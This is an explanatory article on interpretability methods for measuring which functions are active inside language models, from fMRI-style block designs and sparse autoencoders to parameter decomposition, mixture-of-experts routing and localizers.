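# Measuring which functions are active inside a neural network without tracing named circuits

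## What it means to measure a function's activity inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps but doesn't produce a description of what the network's parts do. Most of this research concerns large language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Doing that well on every sort of text takes many kinds of work, such as matching a closing bracket to the one that opened it, recalling a capital city, keeping a French sentence in French, and declining a dangerous request. Any one input calls for only some of them. Measuring functional activity means using readings from a network's internal parts to report which kinds of work it is doing on a given input, and how strongly each is active.

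Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of neural networks, more commonly aims to find circuits. A circuit is a specified set of parts and connections that, according to the investigator, computes a particular behaviour. Researchers who measure a function's activity do not identify a circuit, so the question is how much they can truthfully report without one.

### What there is to read

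A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer takes in the vector at each position and adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads and neurons make most of these additions. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. For example, at a closing bracket, a head can bring over information from the matching opening bracket. Neurons work within one position. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector there, and that number sets how much of a fixed pattern the neuron adds to the stream.

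A component is any internal part of the network whose activity researchers can read, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a unit they extract with a second trained model. A function is a kind of work the network does, described by the inputs that require it and the outputs that depend on it. A group is a set of components that an investigator treats as serving one function, and its activity score is the number assigned to it for a given input.

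Measuring a function usually requires a group of components because a single component rarely has only one function. As exceptions, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a review comparing neuroscience and interpretability methods, mention a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text and another that detects airplanes. More often, a neuron responds to several different things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features have to share them. This makes the reading from one neuron ambiguous, while a pattern across many components is less ambiguous. Superposition also means that two groups can overlap without either being a mistake.

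### Responding, being needed, being understood

Suppose that some group becomes active whenever a user asks for something harmful and the model refuses. An observer might draw three separate conclusions: that the group responds to harmful requests, that refusal depends on the group, or that we now know how the model arrives at a refusal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, base much of their argument on the differences between these claims, noting that a network may carry information it never uses and that we can know a part matters without knowing what it does.

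Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through the refusal case. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. To show that the layer is informative about refusal, one shows that

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

This supports only the claim that an observer can decode refusal from the layer. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. To support a stronger claim, an experimenter has to set $h$ to some other value $\tilde{h}$ and check whether $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ differs from $p(y)$. Ablation, the simplest such intervention, removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average over many inputs or with the value from a different input. If the refusals stop, the layer matters for refusal on the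 tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues warn that this still doesn't show that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.

Toy models show most clearly that a network's activations can track a quantity the network doesn't need, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers (the standard design for language models) on strings of nested brackets. Such a network could track depth, the number of brackets still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe, which is a small model fitted to the activations, recovered depth from the residual stream with a correlation of about 0.67. Removing the directions the probe found did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Blocking attention from a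 closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen connection reduced it by 0.014.

These networks respond to depth but, on this test, do not need it. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention calculation instead, they found that the decodable directions take part in computing where attention goes. A finding that something is "not needed" therefore depends on where and how the experimenter intervenes.

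Limited evidence from less artificial settings points the same way. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a language model that infers its conversation partner's expertise. That attribute is easiest to decode at layer 8, where changing it has no effect on the output, while the same change past the midpoint of the network recovers most of the signal. The result comes from one model and 28 base conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping the activations at some middle-layer positions flipped the predicted count, although a probe could recover little about the count from those activations. A search for components that respond to number could easily miss those positions.

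Ablation can also miss active components. After an experimenter ablates an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies across inputs. A weak effect may mean that the head was inactive or that later components compensated for its removal.

Even a clean ablation result leaves the computation unexplained. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early Atari games console down to its 3,510 transistors. They deleted the transistors one at a time and checked which of three games would still start. Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and deleting any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Deleting any one of the remaining 385 or so stopped some games but not others. It would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey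 Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to depend on. Jonas and Kording add that the deletions might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation, so part of the problem was treating a whole game as one behaviour.

Measuring activity means finding what a group responds to and what depends on it. Circuit analysis studies how the group computes its result, and a measurement of activity can be sound without explaining that.

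### The analogy with brain imaging

Neuroscientists have long worked under the same restriction, on an organ they could not take apart and rerun. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scanner records changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each hold thousands of neurons. A stimulus is on in one block of time and off in the next. Analysts then fit a statistical model to the signal from each voxel and mark the voxel as active if its signal follows the blocks. By comparing responses to pictures of faces and pictures of objects, researchers found a patch of cortex that responds preferentially to faces. Such a map by itself shows only a correlation, as He and colleagues stress in their review. For example, parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, but at the time of the review researchers still debated whether deception depends on them.

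A network is in most respects easier to study than a brain. Experimenters can read every internal value exactly, without averaging over thousands of cells or waiting for blood flow to respond, as in fMRI. They can also insert the activations from one input into the processing of another, which is often infeasible in a brain. But without averaging, they have a very large number of separate values to examine.

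### One measurement from start to finish

Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the block design, almost unchanged, to a language model. They used Galactica-125M, a small model (125 million parameters) that Meta built for scientific text. To every module they attached a hook, a piece of code that saves a value as it passes. The hooks saved 259,744 layer outputs for each generated token. These outputs are the components, and each corresponds to a voxel.

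Nencka and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write 100 short prompts on each of five topics (political science, medical imaging, palaeontology, archaeology and pathology), and sets of prompts on other subjects for the "off" blocks. Each topic had its own experiment, which alternated eleven off blocks with ten "on" blocks about the topic. Each block was a single prompt, from which the model generated up to ten tokens, so an experiment gave at most 210 points in time. Two control experiments replaced the topic prompts, one with strings of random words and the other with off-topic prompts different from those in the off blocks. The researchers ran all seven experiments five times, with fresh prompts in each run.

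The analysis takes one layer output at a time and fits

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the value of the output at token $t$, $x_t$ is 1 in a topic block and 0 in an off block, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Fitted this way, $\beta_0$ is the average value during off blocks and $\beta_1$ is the amount by which the average shifts when the topic comes on. An output counts as active if the shift is too large to put down to chance. With so many outputs, chance gets a great many opportunities: at a plain threshold of p = 0.0001, about 26 of them would pass with nothing going on. Nencka and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which allows for the number of tests by dividing the threshold by it. Each output then has to reach roughly $4 \times 10^{-10}$.

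Two runs on the same topic shared many more active outputs than two experiments on different topics did. Among the different topics, medical imaging and pathology overlapped most, which is what one would hope to see. To form the groups, Nencka and colleagues set one run aside and kept, for each topic, the outputs that were active in at least three of the remaining four. They then scored each group $G$ against the set $A$ of outputs active in an experiment from the held-out run:

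$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{|A \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if the archaeology group has 1,000 outputs and 740 of them are active in the held-out experiment, the score is 74%.

Scores were high where the group matched the topic. A cut-off of 70% correctly identified medical imaging, palaeontology, archaeology and pathology, but missed political science. Picking the highest-scoring group identified all five. Random guessing among five topics would get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. However, the result covers only five decisions from a single held-out run, and Nencka and colleagues call the 70% figure arbitrary.

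The method failed on random text, but the way it failed is partly reassuring. No output was active in three of the four runs in either control experiment, so both groups were empty and their percentages were undefined. An empty group is a sensible result when there is no common topic. The highest-score rule cannot return "none of these", so it had no way to give a sensible result, and it failed on both controls.

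### What the measurement left open

The five groups track subject matter, such as political science, rather than operations, such as pairing brackets. The topic blocks differed from the off blocks in vocabulary, in the facts they touched on and perhaps in style, any of which could make an output active. Nencka and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to use no word more than ten times in a list of prompts, which guards against a single telltale word but hardly at all against a specialist vocabulary. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with their games, because a topic, like a game, draws on many operations at once. A tighter comparison would hold the subject constant and vary only what the text requires the model to do.

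The procedure also classifies an output as "active" based on a test over 21 blocks, so it can't determine whether the output is active on a single prompt, which someone monitoring a model in use would want to know. A p-value alone doesn't distinguish outputs that rise during a topic from outputs that fall.

Nencka and colleagues did not ablate any part of the model, so their experiment gives no evidence that the groups are needed. Their discussion proposes several uses for the groups. Pruning everything outside a group might leave a smaller model that still handles the topic. Fine-tuning could concentrate on the connections associated with a persistent failure. A monitor could halt generation when a group linked to bad behaviour becomes active. The monitor could work even if the group only responds to the behaviour and isn't needed for it, but pruning and targeted fine-tuning assume that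 the groups are needed.

The statistics are also questionable, because the fitted model treats every token as an independent observation even though the ten tokens of a block all continue the same prompt. Nencka and colleagues briefly mention that attention may make successive values correlate. Later measurements suggest that the correlation is large. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that correlations between positions decay more slowly in deeper layers. If any two tokens in a block of ten have correlation $\rho$, the block gives as much information about its average as $10/(1+9\rho)$ independent tokens. If $\rho$ were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, each block would be worth fewer than two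 independent tokens, and the 210 tokens of an experiment would be worth about 38.

In fMRI, modelling autocorrelation badly produces more false positives. Olszowy, Aston and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate autocorrelation modeling substantially improves fMRI reliability*, tested brain scans against stimulus schedules that had never taken place. The two methods that modelled the correlation well marked 0.4% of voxels as active on average, and the two that modelled it badly marked 0.9% and 1.9%. Slower alternation between blocks made the bad methods worse. *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes one remedy, which is to shuffle whole blocks and count how often a shuffled schedule fits the data as well as the real one. Ten topic blocks among 21 allow 352,716 arrangements, so under that test no single layer output could have a p-value below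 about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which is several thousand times the threshold in the Galactica study.

This objection probably does not invalidate the groups. The control compared off-topic prompts with other off-topic prompts. It had the same block structure and presumably much the same dependence between tokens, but nothing in it stayed active across three runs. The number of active outputs in any one run is harder to trust.

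Nencka and colleagues do not break down their 259,744 numbers by kind of module, so it is unclear whether their groups consist mainly of neurons, attention outputs or entries in the residual stream. Similar later studies have been more selective. *FNF* (2026) looks for networks in the signals of neurons alone. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) take features extracted by a second trained model, sort them into 270 groups and test the groups by intervening on them. Because of superposition, a raw layer output can mix several unrelated features, and applying a threshold afterwards will not separate them.

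## Choosing which components to read

Nencka and colleagues recorded all the layer outputs that a hook could save, then used a statistical test to sort them. Most investigators choose their components first, which limits what they can find.

Every transformer contains attention heads, neurons and block outputs, which can all be read in one run of the network. Some architectures also contain experts, which can be read in the same run. Reading SAE latents or parameter subcomponents requires first training a second model to extract them, which can take a lot of compute. This training aims to produce components that each do fewer things.

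### Neurons, block outputs and attention heads

A transformer layer's heads form its attention block, and its neurons form its feed-forward block. Each block's output is the sum of what its heads or neurons add to the residual stream, so it is more mixed than any one of them. In the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons and an output of 768 entries, and every entry is a weighted sum of all 3,072 neurons. The length of the whole output vector is easier to interpret, but it only measures how much the block contributed.

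Neurons are less mixed than block outputs, but they are still mixed. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how mixed neurons are using 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, then fitted a classifier to those neurons alone. If one neuron carries a concept, $k = 1$ should work nearly as well as $k = 64$. In dense models, where every neuron takes part on every token, single neurons often did poorly, and accuracy improved only as $k$ grew. A group of neurons therefore has to be fairly large.

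Attention heads are few (24 in the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied), but one behaviour can be spread across several of them. One head in that model attends mostly to the previous token, so it would normally be called a "previous-token head". Other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to two small pieces of the layer's weights, each spanning all six heads. When they removed the interaction between the two pieces, every head that had attended moderately or strongly to recent tokens stopped doing so. Reading the previous-token head alone would have captured only part of the function.

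### SAE latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $N$ entries. The encoder turns it into a vector $z$ with $F > N$ entries, the latents, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}},\, s\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

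*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses this version. TopK keeps the $s$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in activation space.

Suppose there are five latents, $s = 2$, and the encoder computes 0.3, 2.1, 0.1, 1.4 and 0.6. TopK keeps 2.1 and 1.4, so the reconstruction is 2.1 times the second latent's direction, plus 1.4 times the fourth's, plus the offset. Because only a few latents may be active at once, training tends to produce directions that each account for a recurring ingredient of many vectors. These ingredients aren't labelled in advance, so an investigator learns what a latent tracks by looking at the texts that activate it.

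An SAE covers only the place in the network where its training vectors came from, so reading a whole model takes many SAEs. Herbst and colleagues say that training one for every layer takes a lot of compute. The usual SAE reads one token position at a time, although some newer ones work on averages over a whole conversational turn. An SAE's reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents for one layer of GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after about 10% of its training compute.

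Enlarging the dictionary often splits a broad latent into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues observed this in transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a block's output from its input. The number of latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, from about 4,000 to about 32,000. Because of splitting, a latent can stop activating in some context while the function it tracked continues, since a narrower latent now activates there instead. Retraining may also produce different latents from the same activations.

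An SAE also does not show whether the network uses what its latents describe. An SAE trained on Sharma and colleagues' bracket-matching networks could well have a latent for nesting depth, even though removing nesting depth did not change the networks' accuracy.

### Parameter subcomponents

In adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), Bushnaq and colleagues start from a network's weights instead of its activations. A network seems to use only some of its weights on any one input, so they look for pieces of the weights that the network can do without on most inputs.

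It begins by writing each weight matrix $W$ as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{c} \vec{u}_c\, \vec{v}_c^{\,\top} + \Delta.$$

Each subcomponent $\vec{u}_c \vec{v}_c^{\,\top}$ is a rank-one matrix. It maps an input $x$ to $(\vec{v}_c \cdot x)\,\vec{u}_c$, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. There may be more subcomponents than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate functions stored in superposition. $\Delta$ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, and a penalty keeps it small.

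Next, a second network uses the activations of the model under study to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1, at each token position. A value of 0 means the network predicts that removing some or all of the subcomponent at that position would not change the model's output, while 1 means it predicts that removing any amount would.

Training then tests these predictions by ablation. Each subcomponent gets a mask $m_c$, chosen anywhere between $g_c$ and 1, and the model runs with the altered matrix

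$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, \vec{u}_c\, \vec{v}_c^{\,\top} + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad m_c \in [g_c, 1], \quad m_\Delta \in [0, 1].$$

A subcomponent of importance 1 stays fully on, while one of importance 0 may take any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises the KL divergence between the outputs of the altered and original models, which is 0 when their next-token probabilities are identical and grows as those probabilities move apart. Some masks set these strengths at random, while others are adversarial, meaning that an optimiser adjusts the strengths step by step to make the divergence as large as the allowed ranges permit.

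Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents at once and comparing the outputs is too weak a test. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant even though removing either one alone changes the output. A decomposition could even pass by containing one made-up subcomponent for each training text, designed to reproduce the right output for that text. This would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. Random and adversarial masks rule out such a table because they leave many of the "unimportant" subcomponents partly on, which makes the output wrong.

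The remaining penalties concern how many subcomponents the model needs. One adds up $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents and positions, where $p$ is a positive constant, so marking a subcomponent as important always increases the penalty. This penalty does not favor separating two unrelated mechanisms that fit into one rank-one matrix and never occur on the same token. A further penalty therefore multiplies each $|g_c|^p$ by $\log_2(1 + n_c)$, where $n_c$ is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ for that subcomponent over the batch. Suppose a merged subcomponent is fully important on 200 tokens. Its penalty is $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1530$. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are each fully important on 100 tokens reduces the total to $2 \times 100 \log_2 101 \approx 1332$.

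### How well the decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They excluded the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, which left about 28 million parameters. The model is very small, about half the size of the Galactica model that Nencka and colleagues scanned. Nobody has yet shown that VPD works on a model of the size people use.

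The decomposition allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 of them ended up alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, about 205 of those alive (2.1%) had an importance above zero. A person can look through a list that short, and most of the subcomponents on it seem to have a recognisable role. One is active on coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on newlines and end-of-text markers.

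To check whether the selected subcomponents reproduce the model's behavior, Bushnaq and colleagues compared prediction losses, where lower is better. The original model's loss is 2.71. With all the subcomponents on and the leftover $\Delta$ removed, it is 2.72. Random masks raise it to 2.84, and keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 raises it to 3.02. This last increase, 0.31, is larger than it sounds, because the original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after only 8% of its training compute. It had reached the random-mask loss after about 27%. These percentages compare well with the 10% for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced only one layer, though Bushnaq and colleagues caution that such comparisons assume the two models were trained with similar efficiency.

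Longer adversarial searches break the decomposition. The altered model's KL divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the masks, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the altered model does much worse than uniform guessing, even though the search can weaken each subcomponent only as far as its estimated importance allows.

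So an importance of zero doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent is dispensable in every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can add up tiny, accidental effects from circuitry that is hardly involved. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people would realistically perform. That seems reasonable for measuring activity, where ablations are rarely chosen to do the most damage. They also say they would like substantially more robustness than they achieved, and think it is possible.

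Subcomponents have one clear advantage over transcoders: they don't split when more of them are available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available number from half to four times the original, and between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time (by a slightly different count). Their other comparisons were closer. When a language model had to pick out the example that didn't belong with the others, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 counted as zero. Subcomponents also needed fewer active parts for a given loss, but not when both methods were trained on the same objective.

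A few subcomponents still seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the reading direction and one when it pointed against it. A trained network estimates each subcomponent's importance, and this estimate can differ from how strongly the input interacts with the subcomponent, which is a second possible meaning of "active".

### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the architecture itself divides the neurons into groups. Each layer replaces its single feed-forward block with $E$ parallel ones, the experts. A router, which is a small matrix $W_r$, scores the experts for each token, and only the $k$ highest-scoring ones run:

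$$g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token. The router already computes which experts to use, so logging its choices for every token adds almost no overhead.

The log records which experts ran, but an expert that runs can still output a vector close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure an expert's contribution as $g_i(x) \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, the size of what it adds to the residual stream.

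They also found that neurons inside experts are less mixed than neurons in dense models. A single neuron often identified a concept almost as well as 64 did, especially in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. Part of the gap may come from the method, which reports the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, compared with one block per layer in a dense model. The router also filters the tokens before they reach the classifier. Still, OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that has about seven times as many active parameters, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the result.

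Fairly clean neurons don't make an expert a useful group unless they also serve a common function. Studies published in 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether they do.

### Are experts specialised?

The simplest check is to see which texts reach each expert. If OLMoE routed evenly, each expert would receive 8/64, or 12.5%, of the tokens from every subject. *MoE Lens* (2026) plots the actual shares against that baseline. Lasy and colleagues found that routing stayed close to the proportions of the training corpus, whichever part of the corpus the text came from, so by this measure experts hardly specialise by subject.

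In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and averaged the router's weights within each. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, largely the same experts had the highest average weights in every domain. The researchers then looked in each layer for a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains and strike a good balance between high rank and steady rank. The layers they examined most closely had committees of two to five experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. The smallest share was 29.7%, for two experts in a middle layer of OLMoE.

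A committee appears in nearly every domain by definition, so the finding is that such experts exist and receive so much of the weight. However, the weights come from the last token of each question. If the prompts all end in the same way, as multiple-choice prompts usually do, their last tokens will be similar whatever the subject. Membership also depends on the number of experts per token. When Wang, Xu and colleagues changed this number from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original committee members remained.

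Blocking the committee of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and over a third of questions got no answer. The committee evidently matters, but the experiment did not block other experts for comparison, so it doesn't show that the committee matters more than other experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, took 30 competition mathematics problems and solutions to them written by 60 language models. They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts handled 80% of the routing for each solution. They then measured the overlap between pairs of solutions, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. Overlap was about 60% for solutions to the same problem by different writers, and about the same for solutions to different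 problems by the same writer. It was clearly higher only when both the writer and the problem were the same. The identity of the writer therefore affected routing about as much as the mathematics did.

Their explanation starts from the router being a linear map. If $P$ is the router's matrix and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states (the vectors entering the router) at two tokens, then

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \leq \lVert P \rVert\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert.$$

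Similar hidden states must get similar routing scores, but quite different states can also get the same scores. Routing thus reflects whatever the hidden states have in common, which may be subject matter, grammar, style, or preparation for the coming output. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used nearly the same experts when it read a difficult exam question as when it read an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question, so an investigator who logs only the prompt could miss the difference.

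Experts look more specialised when researchers examine which tokens they receive instead of the topic of the text. *Self-Routing* (2026) studies a model whose router, unusually, has no parameters of its own. It lists the 20 tokens each expert receives most often in about 4.5 million positions of web text. From the middle layers onward, the lists have clear themes, such as punctuation, function words or numbers. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe a similar pattern in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026). Their router separated function words from other words even when both were equally frequent.

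An expert's outputs can be more specialised than its inputs. In OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens. For each expert, they compared the clusters of the tokens it receives, and of the tokens its output makes more likely, with the averages for the layer. The router was selective throughout, but specialisation was strongest in the outputs of late layers, especially with 5,000 clusters. They conclude that late experts perform precise tasks, such as promoting closing brackets inside LaTeX formatting, rather than covering broad subjects.

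That conclusion rests partly on the score being higher at 5,000 clusters than at 10. Finer categories almost always show more difference between two distributions, so some of this gap would appear regardless of what the experts did. The steep rise from early to late layers is better evidence. Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to help describe experts, then built test sentences from the descriptions. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should act at "the" and promote "room". For 30 experts in OLMoE, the tested expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer. The router did not select the tested expert in 80% of the control sentences, which were written for other experts.

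An expert that performs a precise task may also perform others. Lasy and colleagues selected, for each expert, the 20 SAE latents that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped the latents' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single coherent domain would have all 20 latents in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The actual averages were 10.8 clusters for a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Experts are thus more coherent than chance, but they cover many small and mostly unrelated domains. Requiring a single cluster is strict, since an expert on medicine might reasonably cover anatomy and drugs in separate clusters, but this does not fully explain an average near 11.

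Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce this arrangement. First, functions that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, just as features can share neurons. Second, training usually rewards the router for using experts evenly. A small batch of text may cover only a few subjects, so to use experts evenly, the router has to send text on one subject to many of them.

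The result from Lasy and colleagues seems to conflict with that of Herbst and colleagues, who gave experts in the same model a single description each. Most of those descriptions scored well when another language model used them to recognise new examples. The likely reason for the conflict is the choice of examples, since Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the 20 texts in which its contribution peaked, whereas Lasy and colleagues asked what gets an expert selected. An expert can contribute most to one task and less to many others.

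Ternovtsii and Bilak made experts as small as possible, so each reads one direction and writes one direction, much like a parameter subcomponent. Their model has 76 to 84 million parameters, depending on the router, and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. In their own inspection, about 15% of experts were clear specialists and 65% were moderately mixed, although they call such experts "monosemantic by construction" (limited to one meaning). Most of the rest absorbed very common tokens or turned one kind of word into another.

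Even so, some of the specialists affect the output in the expected way. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34%, and blocking another lowered the probability of place names and similar words by 23%. Rewriting a geographic expert's output cut the probability of geographic words by 46%, with no change on unrelated prompts. For numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover", blocking the chosen expert had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but each layer has 1,024 experts, so a random one would rarely be in use. A fairer test would compare the chosen expert with others that the router had selected.

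### How the findings fit together

These results conflict only if "specialised" means the same thing in each. In a made-up example, a layer sends each token to a single expert. Expert A receives punctuation and function words, which make up half of the tokens in both legal and mathematical texts. Expert B receives 2% of the tokens in both and promotes closing brackets. Expert C receives 3% of the tokens in both, but handles case citations in the legal texts and matrix notation in the mathematical ones.

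If we average the routing weights by subject, A is the only expert in the committee, and none of the three experts favours either subject. B is highly specialised when judged by the tokens it promotes. The latents that predict C fall into two unrelated clusters, and blocking C damages citations in legal texts and matrices in mathematical texts. Two solutions to the same problem, one written in prose and the other in symbols, will use the three experts in different proportions. All of the published patterns can therefore occur in one layer.

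It is therefore best to treat an expert as a component that may serve several functions. Its entry in the router's log is more informative when investigators compare matched texts token by token, rather than averaging over subjects, and include the text the model generates. The log omits attention heads and, in models such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the shared experts that run on every token.

The choice of component depends mainly on the kind of model and on whether someone has already paid for the training.

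| Component | Cost before the first reading | How mixed | What it misses | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | None | Often several functions each in dense models | Functions spread over many neurons, unless the group is large | No second model is available |
| Block outputs | None | The most mixed | Which function inside the block is active | Only the location of the activity matters |
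| Attention heads | None | Often several behaviours each | Behaviours shared between heads | The function moves information between positions |
| SAE latents | Training an SAE for each place to be read | Less mixed, but prone to splitting | Whatever the reconstruction loses, and whether the network uses the feature | A good SAE for the model already exists |
| Parameter subcomponents | Decomposing the whole model | Mostly one role, sometimes two | Effects that the importance estimate gets wrong | The model is very small and the question is what the output needs |
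| Experts | None | Usually several narrow functions | Attention heads and shared experts | The model has experts and a cheap first reading is enough |

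## Building a group for a function named in advance

An investigator who already knows which function to measure can build a group for it with a localizer, which is a pair of input sets. One set requires the function, and the other is as similar as possible but doesn't require it. The group consists of the components that respond more to the first set than to the second. Neuroscientists use localizers to find, for example, the language areas of a particular person's brain before running an experiment on those areas. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied three localizers from neuroscience to language models. The method worked far better for language than for reasoning or social inference, and researchers who have since used it disagree about how much to trust it.

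### The procedure

The first step is to write the two input sets. For language, AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 lists of twelve made-up words such as "comblision". They ran each input through the model and recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries in the stream has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 components. They compared the absolute values of the activations, so an entry at −3 counts the same as an entry at 3.

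Each component then gets a selectivity statistic, in this case Welch's $t$:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{F} - \bar a_i^{C}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(s_i^{F})^2}{n_F} + \dfrac{(s_i^{C})^2}{n_C}}}$$

Here $\bar a_i^{F}$ and $\bar a_i^{C}$ are the component's average activations on the function set and the control set, $s_i^{F}$ and $s_i^{C}$ are the standard deviations, and $n_F$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of inputs. The statistic is large when the averages are far apart compared with how much the component's activation varies between inputs. Suppose a component averages 1.8 on sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 1.2 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Its $t$ is 9.3 with 240 inputs in each set, but only 1.9 with ten.

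The investigator ranks the components by $t$ and keeps a fixed share, often the top 1%, which is 1,310 components here. Nencka and colleagues kept only outputs that passed a significance test, so their groups could be empty. Keeping a fixed share always produces a group of the same size, even if the function uses only fifty components or the model doesn't have the function.

Finally, the investigator freezes the list and scores it on new inputs, most simply by averaging the activations of its members.

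### What the control set removes

Many components are active on any input. Comparing sentences with lists of non-words cancels out the components that respond to text length, token position or the presence of letters, because both sets share these features. The remaining differences should depend on real words or grammar.

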